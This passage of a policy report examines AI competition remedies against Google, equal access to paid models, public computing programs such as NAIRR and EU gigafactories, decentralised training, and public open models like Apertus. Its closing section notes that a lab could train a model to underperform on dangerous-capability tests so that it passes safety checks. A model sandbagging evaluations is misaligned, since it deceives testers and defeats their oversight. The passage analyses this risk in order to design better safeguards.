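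An assistant that can read a screen and press buttons could also read a bank balance and send money. Google may therefore require rivals to meet privacy and security standards for five of the most sensitive features. It must publish its final terms by 1 May 2027 and decide on each application within four weeks.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) objects that this gives Google too much control over its competitors. Google, or a certifier it approves, will judge each rival. Google can also revoke certificates, and it appoints the body that hears appeals. Some of the criteria are vague, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The five restricted features are the ones a competing assistant needs most. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission ruled out letting the gatekeeper choose who benefits.

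The Commission could have limited access without giving Google so much say. EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, had suggested in *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026) that every app should get ordinary access and that deeper access should depend on certification under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose standards Google would not have written. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), from the think tank Bruegel, called the April draft of the order well targeted, but that draft didn't yet contain the order's certification scheme. On 28 September, Google and its parent company, Alphabet, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, according to Digital Policy Alert. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

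### Sharing Google's search data

Chatbots need search to answer questions about recent events, and Google has far more data than anyone else about what people search for and click on. The EU's Digital Markets Act has required Google to share this data since March 2024, but Google's first offer removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries and excluded chatbots. Hardly anyone accepted it. After two years of talks, the European Commission set out Google's obligations in *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

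In August 2024, the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally monopolised search. Judge Amit Mehta extended the remedies to generative AI so that Google couldn't use its dominance in search to win that market too. The judgment that accompanied the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) prohibits Google from, for example, making a phone manufacturer distribute Gemini in order to get Google Maps. It also requires Google to share data with "Qualified Competitors" and supply them with search results.

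| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Search engines and chatbots with at least 50,000 monthly EU users, and either two years in business there or, for new firms, over €50 million in capital | Competitors with secure systems, regular audits, no national-security risk and a plan to compete |
| Who decides | Google applies set criteria, and independent auditors check compliance | Government enforcers, advised by a technical committee |
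| Price | Google's extra costs plus a limited return | For search results, no worse than any other customer's |
| Timing | Sharing starts in January 2027 | Six years, with most duties due from mid-2026 |

Sharing search data creates a new privacy risk because people search for information about their illnesses and debts. The EU order requires Google to remove names and rare terms and put each user in a group of at least 1,000 similar users. It also bars recipients from linking the data to other records. In the American case, Google wanted competitors to requalify every year. The enforcers called this red tape and preferred audits, but Judge Mehta sided with Google because an audit might discover misuse only after it had caused harm.

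ITIF, an American technology think tank, warns in *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Proposed Measures for Google Search Data* (2026) that the draft measures would let competitors free-ride on Google's work and would harm innovation in search. The final order limits free-riding by excluding Google's algorithms, delaying the data by at least a week and ending each recipient's access after five years. The objection would be stronger against a duty to share a model's outputs, because a developer spends billions to make the model, whereas users produce search records just by searching.

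The American remedies are still in dispute. Google appealed and argued that the data-sharing mandate shouldn't take effect during the appeal (MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*). The enforcers cross-appealed to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), more than two years after the court found that Google had a monopoly.

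### Equal access to a paid model

Frontier developers often compete with their own customers. Anthropic sells Claude to companies that make coding tools and also sells its own. In June 2025 it cut most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. Two months later Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking terms that forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products, though it said OpenAI could still run safety tests.

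A non-discrimination duty would require a developer to offer outside companies the same models its own apps use, at the same time and speed. Price would be harder to police, because a developer doesn't pay itself for using its models. Suppose it sells a coding assistant for $100 a month. A competitor that matched this price would pay the developer $90 for the same amount of model use and have $25 of other costs, so it would lose $15 a month on every customer. For an equally efficient competitor to break even, the developer would have to cut the wholesale price to $75 or charge $115 for its own product. European regulators can punish this practice, called a margin squeeze, under competition law. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that a company with no antitrust duty to sell wholesale can't be liable for a margin squeeze.

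The duty could also protect people who mean harm, because a developer that fears a lawsuit may hesitate to close an account that looks like part of a distillation network. The law would have to let the developer suspend the account first and give its reasons soon afterwards.

### When a developer refuses on safety grounds

Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The developer uses the model in its own security product but refuses to give a smaller security company access to it, saying that wider access would be dangerous. The danger may be real, the developer may be protecting its product from competition, or both may be true.

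In a fair procedure, the developer would publish its conditions for access before anyone applied, limit them to preventing harm to outsiders, and apply them to its own product. Vague conditions can let a developer reject applicants at will. Google wanted to supply search results only on "ordinary commercial" terms, and DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes on privacy, feared that Google would reject its stronger privacy protections as out of the ordinary. Mehta mostly refused to let Google use that phrase.

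The applicant would then have to show who owns it, how it guards its passwords and how it checks its own customers. An outside auditor could confirm this without telling the developer who those customers are. This step might resolve many refusals. For example, a plan to resell access to anonymous users would be dangerous, but identity checks could fix that.

If the dispute continued, a neutral body such as AISI or CAISI would test both products, perhaps by sending each one 200 requests for help with an attack. If the developer's product helped with four and the applicant's with six, chance could easily explain the difference, and the safety argument would fail. If the applicant's product helped with 30, the refusal would be justified until the applicant fixed it. Detecting smaller differences would take more requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% in the share of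 requests a product helps with, the testers would need about 1,140 requests for each product.

Equal treatment isn't enough if both products are dangerous, so the testers would also need an absolute limit on risk. No product that exceeded it could be sold, whoever made it. If the developer claimed that nobody outside the company could safely use the model, it would have to withdraw its own security product too. Accepting that loss would make its claim much more believable.

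Delay could still give the developer most of what it wanted, as it did for AT&T. The four-week limit in the Android order is a reasonable model, and the applicant could use a less capable version while it waited. In an emergency, the developer could cut off a customer immediately but would have to send its evidence to the neutral body within days.

Either side could appeal to a court or tribunal that the developer had no part in choosing. The appeal would involve secrets on both sides, such as the applicant's plans and the details of dangerous tests. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026) deals with a similar problem. It lets Google object when the technical committee recommends certifying a competitor, but Google can see the information behind the recommendation only if it believes in good faith that it needs to. The judge worried that competitors would otherwise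 withhold information.

The developer could disconnect a wrongly approved customer, but that wouldn't undo an attack that had already happened. The procedure would also fail if the testers lacked the staff to keep up with new models, or relied on the developer to tell them what to look for.

### Selling the right to distil

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that closed developers consider voluntarily selling distillation rights to American open-weight developers, who could then legally train on the best closed models' outputs. Hedlin wants the United States to lead in open models partly so that it can spread better safeguards with them.

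A closed developer can profit from selling a licence to a competitor that gives its product away, even if closed developers as a group lose. Suppose an open model would normally catch up after four months and then take $200 million a month from closed developers' sales. If a licence lets it catch up after one month, closed developers lose an extra $600 million in total. A seller with a third of the market loses about $200 million of that and its competitors lose the rest, so any fee above $200 million would make the sale worthwhile.

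The buyer may not be able to pay that much; Hedlin notes that some open-weight developers struggle to raise money. It will also be reluctant to pay if others can copy the same outputs without permission or consequences. A market in distillation rights therefore depends on curbing at least some unauthorised distillation.

In this example, the licence also gives defenders three months less to prepare. The contract could restore that time by requiring the buyer to wait before publishing the weights. It could also require the buyer to test the most dangerous version anyone could make from them. The seller could leave hacking and biology out of the outputs it supplied. As with filtered training data, that would probably work better for biology than for hacking.

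Sellers could not attach such conditions to a compulsory licence unless the law provided for them. If the licence covered only models on sale, it could also encourage developers to keep their best models in-house, as Gold's proposed law could.

### Use without the ability to build

Critics can fairly object that most of these mandates spread the use of frontier models but not the ability to make them. The Google orders even include this limit explicitly. The EU forbids recipients of Google's search data from training general-purpose AI models on it. Mehta agreed that competitors shouldn't train language models on the search results Google supplies, although they may use the shared user data to improve their search engines and chatbots.

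This limit doesn't matter to a hospital that only wants a dependable supplier, and people worried about misuse may welcome it. But the mandates would do little to prevent the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe, since a company could comply fully and still have a much better model in-house.

Access might help some companies develop their own models later. A firm that sells an assistant built on someone else's model gains income, customers and records of what they need. It could then adapt an open model, as the owner of Cursor has done with Chinese ones. But it might keep renting, as many new telephone companies did, because none of the five duties would supply the chips to train a frontier model.

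## Public computing programs

Public computing programs, unlike the access mandates, supply chips and give users free or discounted time on them. The programs running in late 2026 can support hundreds of modest projects, but none could train frontier models as fast as the leading laboratories do.

### How a program shares out its chips

The National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research, launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the application procedure in detail. Applicants submit a proposal of under three pages describing their project and how much computing it needs. At least two reviewers normally judge it. A committee with members from every organisation that supplies computing then matches the successful projects to machines, and may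 change the amount of computing they receive. Applicants hear within three months. Successful applicants have a year to use their computing time and must publish their results.

According to *NAIRR Program*, a page from Argonne National Laboratory's computing centre (ALCF), US universities, non-profits and government agencies can apply to the programme, as can start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. Most of the machines are open to foreign citizens who work for an eligible American organisation.

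NAIRR coordinates other organisations' computers. In January 2026 its federally funded machines included about 1,360 H100-class chips at five university centres, along with many older chips. Some of these machines also served other NSF programs. Companies provided the rest, including cloud computing and credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Donations can be unreliable, as Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's cloud offers were all paused that month.

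The amounts of computing are small by industry standards. In one sample application, a class of 150 students needs 3,000 chip-hours for its final projects. The cloud company Voltage Park gave the NAIRR Pilot a million hours on H100s, according to the company's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). That equals 114 chips running for a year.

### Programs in other places

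California's 2025 AI safety law, Senate Bill 53, calls for a plan for CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud computing cluster that would belong to the University of California if possible. But the CalCompute section takes effect only if the legislature funds it, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal website, and the state left CalCompute out of the 2026 budget. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that an independent group is writing the plan anyway, with the responsible agency's approval, and expects to finish by 1 January.

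Britain's AI Research Resource relies mainly on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. It opened fully in July 2025, when the government said it would expand the whole resource twentyfold by 2030.

Through the IndiaAI Mission, India pays part of the bill when start-ups, researchers and public bodies rent chips from approved private companies. By late 2025 the programme offered more than 38,000 chips of various kinds at about ₹65 (less than a dollar) an hour.

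The European Union has the largest plans. According to EuroHPC JU, the joint body through which the EU and European governments buy supercomputers, the EU already has 19 "AI factories", at a cost of €2.6 billion. These are supercomputing centres that also help companies and researchers use AI. The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) invite companies to build much larger "gigafactories", with at least 75,000 H100 equivalents at the smaller sites and 100,000 at the larger ones.

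The EU would pay up to €500 million for each of four smaller AI gigafactories and €1 billion for each of three larger ones, and national governments would match those amounts, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website. That would bring public funding to €10 billion, and the EU hopes private investors will add another €20 billion. But only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). Most of the public money depends on the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028.

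The bidding has gone slowly. The EU moved its November deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). It later gave bidders for the smaller sites until 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their own budgets (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). In November, Nokia, Telia and three other companies announced a joint bid for a Nordic-Baltic site (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026).

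| Program | Public money | Chips | Users | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | $35 million over five years for an operations centre; $100 million for regional hubs | About 1,360 of the H100 class, plus older chips and donations | About 900 research teams and educators since 2024 | Becoming a lasting program |
| CalCompute | None yet | None | None | Plan due on 1 January 2027 |
| UK AI Research Resource | £300 million announced in 2023 | 5,448 in Isambard-AI, plus a smaller machine in Cambridge | Researchers, small companies, public bodies | Running and expanding |
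| EU AI factories | €2.6 billion | About 24,000 H100 equivalents in the largest | Researchers, start-ups, small companies | 19 selected sites |
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion, mostly not guaranteed | 75,000–100,000 H100 equivalents or more per site | The same, plus larger companies and public authorities | Bidding under way |
| IndiaAI Mission | ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) over five years, partly for computing | More than 38,000 of mixed types in late 2025 | Start-ups, researchers, students, public bodies | Running |

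The budgets don't all cover the same things. NAIRR's $35 million pays for a website, user support and an organisation to run the program. Anthropic spent that much on compute about every eight hours in the third quarter of 2026.

The EU and national governments will buy a guaranteed share of the gigafactories' computing time but will not own the sites. Companies will run them on what the tender calls a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes this public money as guaranteed demand for sites that will each cost at least €4–5 billion. The arrangement attracts private capital, but it lets operators choose who buys the remaining time, within the rules.

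Those rules are meant to protect Europe from the kind of sudden cut-off that Anthropic's customers suffered in June. A European-controlled organisation must lead each project, and users' data must stay in the EU, beyond the reach of foreign courts. The chips will still be mostly American, and although the European Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure them, a US export order could override those letters. Washington would find it much harder to disable installed chips than to stop the next delivery, so a gigafactory would offer some protection for a few years.

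### One frontier model or 500 projects

Suppose a public site has 100,000 chips, each of which does 400 trillion useful operations a second. That is about 40% of an H100's theoretical maximum for this kind of arithmetic, a reasonable rate for a well-run training job. Suppose also that a frontier training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about half as many as the leading models of 2026. The whole site could finish the run in:

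5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

If the operator divides the site equally among 500 projects, each gets 200 chips and would need about 198 years to complete the same run. The operator therefore has to choose between supporting broad research and attempting one frontier run at any given time.

The next table applies the same assumptions to existing hardware. It includes Colossus, the data centre in Memphis where Elon Musk's xAI had installed about 200,000 Nvidia chips by mid-2025. Companies have built larger sites since.

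| Hardware | H100 equivalents (approximate) | Time for one run, using everything |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR's newest federally funded chips | 1,360 | 29 years |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 7 years |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 20 months |
| A larger EU gigafactory | 100,000 | 145 days |
| Colossus, mid-2025 | 200,000 | 72 days |
| All of OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | 1.74 million | 8 days |

Training on the public machines would take longer than these times suggest, because no program could turn away all its other users for months. NAIRR's chips are also spread across several states, and training one model across distant sites is slow. If public bodies got a third of a gigafactory's time in return for a third of the funding, the run would take 14 months.

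The 145 days cover only the final training run. If that run took a tenth of the research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, a public laboratory would need the whole site for about four years to produce one model, and frontier models would have advanced by then. The laboratory could save some of that time by copying methods that others had already tested.

If all seven gigafactories met their targets, they would have the equivalent of 600,000 H100s, slightly less than the fifth-largest developer used at the end of 2025. If OpenAI's supply kept quadrupling each year, it would have the equivalent of about 28 million H100s by the end of 2027, before some of the gigafactories are likely to open. The combined target for all seven is about 2% of that.

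A few hundred chips can still do useful research. One of the 500 projects could carry out 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, about eight times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. *Deep Ignorance* tested filtering dangerous biology out of training data, using models with 6.9 billion weights trained on about 550 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so 200 chips could produce one such model in a little over three days.

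### What the programs have produced

Most published evidence is about how many people a program has served. NSF says the NAIRR pilot supported more than 800 research projects, with help from over 25 companies and non-profits. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, counts about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 states in the first two and a half years. Bruch works for the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which won the contract to run the permanent program.

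These figures show that researchers want the computing time and that it reaches places without a large AI industry, but not what the researchers would have achieved without it. Some would have found other chips or done a smaller version of the same study. NSF could get a better answer by comparing the papers, software and companies produced by applicants who narrowly won time with those produced by applicants who narrowly missed it.

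The National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge* warns that the number of researchers who depend on shared computing and the price of the hardware are both growing faster than public investment. A program with a fixed budget will therefore have to reject more researchers or give each one less computing.

### Safety conditions

Users of a public computer, unlike people who download a model's weights, have to apply for access, and the operator can attach conditions and end a project if its users break them.

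Public computing programs commonly check applicants' identities. NAIRR applicants must list every team member, and Argonne's call rejects personal email addresses such as Gmail. These checks keep out anonymous applicants but not someone with a stolen university password. An operator could require stronger proof of identity for access to hundreds of chips than for a student's use of one. ACCESS, an older NSF program that allocates scientific computing resources, already reviews large requests more closely than small ones.

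A program can also limit large training runs, because applicants have to say in advance how many chip-hours they need. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million H100-hours at 400 trillion operations a second. David Sacks considers that threshold too low for national rules, but each of the 500 projects would use only 1.75 million H100-hours in a year. The operator could require safety tests only from applicants who wanted more than 7 million hours. It would have to count related applications together so that a team couldn't avoid the tests by dividing a large run into several small ones.

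Limits on how much computing a project gets miss dangerous work that needs few chips. Removing a model's safeguards can take less than $200 worth of computing, so an operator also has to ask what a project is for. NAIRR's published review criteria cover the project's relevance, feasibility and needs, and the team's experience, but not whether the work could help someone cause mass harm. A program could send proposals on pathogens or automated hacking to a specialist panel and review the rest as before.

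NAIRR's publication requirement would also need an exception. Publishing is a fair return for public money for most research, but a team that found a cheap way to restore a model's knowledge of pathogens should not have to publish the method. The program could let the team report it to a government testing body such as CAISI instead.

Programs can reserve computing time for safety research. NAIRR's first call gave priority to work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and Britain promised its AI Safety Institute, now AISI, priority on the AI Research Resource. A tenth of a 100,000-chip site would be a large reserve. Those 10,000 chips could train two models with 10²⁵ operations each, one with dangerous biology filtered out and one without, in about 58 days. The same comparison at 5 × 10²⁶ operations each would take them nearly eight years. The whole site would need most of a year, so the operator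 would have to decide whether one frontier-scale safety experiment was worth shutting out all other users for that long.

California's Government Operations Agency proposed in November that CalCompute should let independent researchers test advanced AI systems. According to StateScoop, a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verification organisations would fund this. Testers would then depend less on developers' goodwill, but the surcharge might not raise much. If, hypothetically, it were 10% and the fees totalled $100 million, it would raise $10 million, enough to rent about 570 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each.

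Independence also depends on who reads the applications. The NAIRR committee that matches projects to machines includes the companies that donate computing, so a company could learn that someone planned to test its models. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from the companies. A safety program should offer the same protection to all applicants.

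However, privacy may make misuse harder to detect. Under the gigafactory tender, users will keep exclusive control of their data and models, which could prevent the operator from looking inside a suspicious job. The operator could still see how many chips the job used and for how long. None of these conditions affects people who rent chips commercially, so they reduce only the risk that a public program adds.

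### Training on scattered computers

Volunteers or small companies could try to train a model together over the internet instead of at one large site. The main obstacle is communication, because chips training the same model have to keep combining their updates to its weights. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A fast 400-gigabit-per-second link in a data centre can send that much in about three seconds, while a 100-megabit-per-second home connection would need about three hours.

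One solution is for groups of chips to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect and its partners used a similar approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, using computers on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, so a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ would be about 8,000 times larger. Later projects have attempted bigger models.

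With DiLoCo, each participant still needs enough memory for the whole model. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) proposes dividing the model into blocks so that each computer trains only one. Toth and Oprisa work for Spheroid Labs, which is developing the system. In ordinary training, an early block can't learn until the later blocks have passed back the error in the final answer. BlockTrain instead trains each block separately to recover the right answer from a copy blurred with random noise. Early blocks practise on very noisy copies and later blocks on clearer ones. To produce text, the finished model starts with pure noise and passes it through the blocks in order.

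Toth and Oprisa tested BlockTrain on Wikipedia text and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when it predicts the next character. Lower is better. With a small model on a single chip, BlockTrain reached 3.89, close to the 3.74 of a conventionally trained model. A run over the public internet reached only about 6.1.

They also simulated computers that respond late or drop out. When 86% of the updates arrived in time, the model learned as well as it did without delays or dropouts, but training took nearly five times as long. When only 22% arrived in time, perplexity rose from about 6.8 to 9.9.

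A frontier run would need a great many participants. Matching the 100,000-chip site would take 800,000 good home graphics cards, assuming each managed 50 trillion useful operations a second and never had to wait for the others. If owners left their cards on for only eight hours a day, it would take 2.4 million. Nobody has organised anything close to this, and a company that could recruit so many people might find it easier to rent a data centre.

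If the method worked at that scale, it would spread the ability to train without letting a government choose who gets it. It would also weaken rules that depend on computing power. Inspectors can find a building that uses as much electricity as a city, and a cloud company can report a customer who rents 50,000 chips. A training run on a million home computers in 60 countries would be much harder to find, especially since each owner has only one piece of the model and may not know what the model is for. Organisers would still have to recruit the owners, coordinate the work and perhaps pay them, so governments could look for the organisers instead.

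Controls may weaken much sooner for training that improves an existing model. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing goes into letting the model attempt tasks, which separate computers can do with little communication. In 2025, Prime Intellect used scattered computers this way to improve a model with 32 billion weights. Reinforcement learning on a far larger scale gave GLM-5.3 its hacking ability. A group attempting something similar could start from published weights and might never need a data centre large enough for a regulator to notice.

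## Publicly funded models

A public program can pay for one model that everyone may use instead of dividing its chips among hundreds of projects. How capable that model has to be depends on its purpose.

### Four uses for a public model

A public model can be a fallback if a private company or a foreign government withdraws access. It must do essential work adequately and already be running on machines that neither of them controls. The Swiss canton of Ticino, for example, uses a public model in an in-house service to translate sensitive government documents, a task that a model two years behind the frontier can do.

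The closer a public model comes to matching a company's model, the less the company can charge. If the public model costs 20 cents per task to run and a customer values the company's model at $1.00 more per task, the company can charge almost $1.20 before the customer switches. If the public model improves until the difference is 30 cents, the limit falls to 50 cents. Private open-weight models already limit prices this way, so a public model lowers them further only where it is a better substitute than those models.

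Researchers mainly need access to the training data, the code and the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved partway through training). Few companies publish all of these. The *Deep Ignorance* experiment, which tested filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, required control over that data and used models far from the frontier. But some dangerous abilities appear only in the strongest models, so researchers can't answer every question by studying weaker ones.

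To limit the power of the leading AI companies, a publicly funded model has to match their models, and match them again every few months. Asawa and Gonzalez point out in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026) that nobody can enforce safeguards on a state-of-the-art model once its weights are public. Weaker open models avoid this problem but do not reduce the leading companies' power. A publicly funded model that is safe to publish may therefore be too weak to compete.

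### Switzerland's Apertus

Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. The larger of its two main versions has 70 billion weights. The team first trained it on 15 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 chips at once. For version 1.5, released on 24 July 2026, they trained it on 2 trillion more tokens and added the ability to understand images, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the training took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations in total, less than 1% of what a leading model takes.

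EPFL's *Apertus* reports that the project received more than 10 million chip-hours on the Alps supercomputer and funding from the board that governs the Swiss federal universities. Renting that much computing at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $20 million.

Anyone can download Apertus's weights, data, code and checkpoints, and the licence allows commercial use. But keeping the model open takes effort with every version. The AI Accountability Lab, which grades developers' public summaries of their training data, gave the first Apertus summary 93% for transparency and version 1.5's summary 54%. It noted that the version 1.5 team had disclosed using web crawlers but hadn't explained how it used them.

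Ibrahim (2026) reported in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus had passed four million downloads by September. Downloads overstate use, and the project's community lead knew of only about 70 outside deployments and just over 100 adapted versions. Singapore's national AI program adapted Apertus for South-East Asian languages because it could see exactly what data the model was trained on. A newsroom in Basel uses Apertus to search years of parliamentary transcripts (CSCS, 2026).

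Apertus performs worse than competing models. In *Apertus 1.5*, the Zurich agency Liip reports asking the model 20 questions about the city and rating 15 of its answers good, compared with 13 for the first version and 19 for the commercial model GPT-5.6 Luna. Chance could explain differences that small, but on the Apertus team's own benchmarks, the 70-billion-weight model is also well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

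Estimates of the overall gap vary widely. Federico Magnolfi, whose company builds services on Apertus, told Ibrahim that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out in September 2025. Martin Jaggi, one of the project's leaders, told the Swiss software company ti&m that fully open models in general were a few months behind open-weight models, which were a few months behind the frontier. For Apertus, Magnolfi's figure fits the benchmarks and the small training budget better, and version 1.5 is still the same base model with extra training.

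The Apertus team doesn't claim to compete with frontier companies. The model already works as a fallback for some tasks, and researchers use it in their work. Jaggi says they have based more than 100 publications on it. Getting closer to the frontier would take far more computing, and the project's community lead concedes that people already debate the project's share of Switzerland's public computing.

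### OLMo and Marin

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, develops the OLMo models and publishes their data, code and checkpoints as well as their weights. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation promised Ai2 $75 million over five years to build open models for science, and Nvidia promised another $77 million. Together, the grants would cover about a day and a half of Anthropic's recent compute spending.

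Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, with up to 32 billion weights. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, its reasoning version scored 80–86%, depending on who ran the test, while the first Apertus scored 65–68% with more than twice as many weights. At launch, Olmo 3 nearly matched a Chinese open-weight model of the same size that was seven months old. Olmo 3 is therefore at least a year and a half behind the frontier at the end of 2026.

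The largest fully open project relies on donated chips. In September 2026, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a model with 535 billion weights, trained on chips donated by the foundation of Lori Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The model uses only 23 billion of its weights for each token, which makes training much cheaper. Anyone could watch the run live, and the team published a forecast of the model's test score in advance, so it couldn't quietly drop a disappointing result.

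### The Genesis Open Models Initiative

The US government's project is larger and less open. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative in August to produce open-weight models for science. The first, Genesis-Science-1, will have about a trillion weights. In *Genesis-Science-1* (2026), Arcee AI promised the model's release by the end of the year.

Arcee, a private company, is training the model and finding the computing power. The department's laboratories supply data, realistic tasks and scientists to judge the results. Arcee's previous large model, with 400 billion weights, cost about $20 million, according to *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026). Arcee and the department announced no performance target, so the new model's distance from the frontier will be unclear until outsiders test it.

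Genesis-Science-1 will practise on the messy material that scientists inherit, such as old code, unfinished simulations and conflicting logs. In the laboratories, it will run inside a system that restricts its tools, records its actions and asks people to approve decisions about safety, publication and computing time. These controls are not built into the model's weights. The U.S. Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* tells institutions that hold the model to design and enforce their own controls, but someone who wants to misuse it won't do this.

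| Model | Weights | Training compute, compared with a leading model | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | 70 billion | About 0.7% | Weights, data, code, checkpoints |
| Olmo 3 | 32 billion | About 0.1% | Weights, data, code, checkpoints |
| Marin | 535 billion (23 billion per token) | About 0.25% | Code, experiments and training logs, during the run |
| Genesis-Science-1 | About 1 trillion | Not announced | Weights, technical report and demonstrations, promised for 2026 |

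### Ways to pay for a stronger model

A government can build a model directly, with its own staff or a contractor. It chooses the priorities and keeps the expertise, but it pays even if the model is poor. Asawa and Gonzalez want new non-profit institutions that work at the frontier, train researchers and advise policymakers. They note that the frontier laboratories had similar aims before they needed investors, and so propose that government, industry and philanthropists guarantee permanent funding. They wouldn't require these institutions to publish every model's weights. Vetted outside researchers could study a model's internals under rules that its developer didn't write.

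Direct spending also competes with other science. The open models come from a wider program, the Genesis Mission. Its head, Darío Gil, has denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to the program (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

A cheaper method is to change what the government buys. Hedlin proposes that agencies prefer secure, high-performing American open-weight models to closed ones where they benefit from adapting and running a model themselves. The Energy Department already does this to some extent. Reflection AI is to supply models to its national laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). Procurement gives a developer steady income, but a few agencies' orders won't pay for a frontier training program.

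Hedlin's largest proposal is an advance market commitment. The government would publish performance and safety criteria and promise a fixed sum to American laboratories that deliver open-weight models meeting them. It would pay nothing before delivery and take no equity. Hedlin thinks the promise would have to be worth tens of billions of dollars, and expects it to help laboratories raise private money now.

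The best-known precedent is a 2009 commitment by five governments and the Gates Foundation to spend $1.5 billion on pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers got a subsidy on early doses in return for capping the price of later doses at $3.50 each. They received the subsidy only on doses that countries ordered, so a vaccine that passed its trials but drew no orders would have earned them nothing.

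Paying on delivery moves the risk to the laboratories, and they will charge for it. A laboratory that must spend $3 billion for a one-in-three chance of winning needs a reward of at least $9 billion to break even, unless it expects other income. If three laboratories try and one wins, the public pays as much as it would have paid to fund all three. The advantage of paying on delivery is that the public pays nothing if they all fail.

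### Writing the criteria, and gaming them

A workable contract might require a model to match the best closed model of six months earlier on a scale like the one CAISI uses, at no more than a set cost per task. The model would also have to add no significant risk, even after government testers had retrained it to be as dangerous as they could make it. Open models are already only four to seven months behind closed ones, so a model that met this target would be roughly as capable as those Chinese companies release for free. The public would be paying for an American supplier and better safeguards. A one-month target would produce a more capable model but leave defenders less time to prepare.

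Laboratories would have several ways to collect the money without delivering what the government wanted:

| Criterion | How a laboratory could game it | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| High test scores | Train on the test questions or close copies | Use private tasks, and replace them after each submission |
| Passing once | Submit many versions until one gets lucky | Limit attempts, and repeat any pass on new tasks |
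| High ability | Spend huge amounts of computing on each answer | Cap the cost per task |
| American development | Retrain and rename a Chinese model | Inspect training records and checkpoints |
| Wide use | Pay for automated downloads | Count use by independent, paying institutions |

An inadequate model can pass by luck if a laboratory submits enough versions of it. If each version has a 5% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty passes is 64%. Requiring a second pass on new tasks cuts each version's chance to 0.25% and the chance that at least one passes to about 5%.

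Safety is the hardest criterion to protect, because the laboratory earns billions if the testers find nothing. It could train the model to do badly on anything that looks like a test of dangerous ability. Retraining the model would reveal some of the hidden ability, but a bigger effort can find abilities that a short one misses, as happened with GLM-5.3. The government could withhold a third of the payment for a year and cancel it if outsiders found a serious danger. That would encourage the laboratory to look harder, though the weights would already be public by the time outsiders found the danger.

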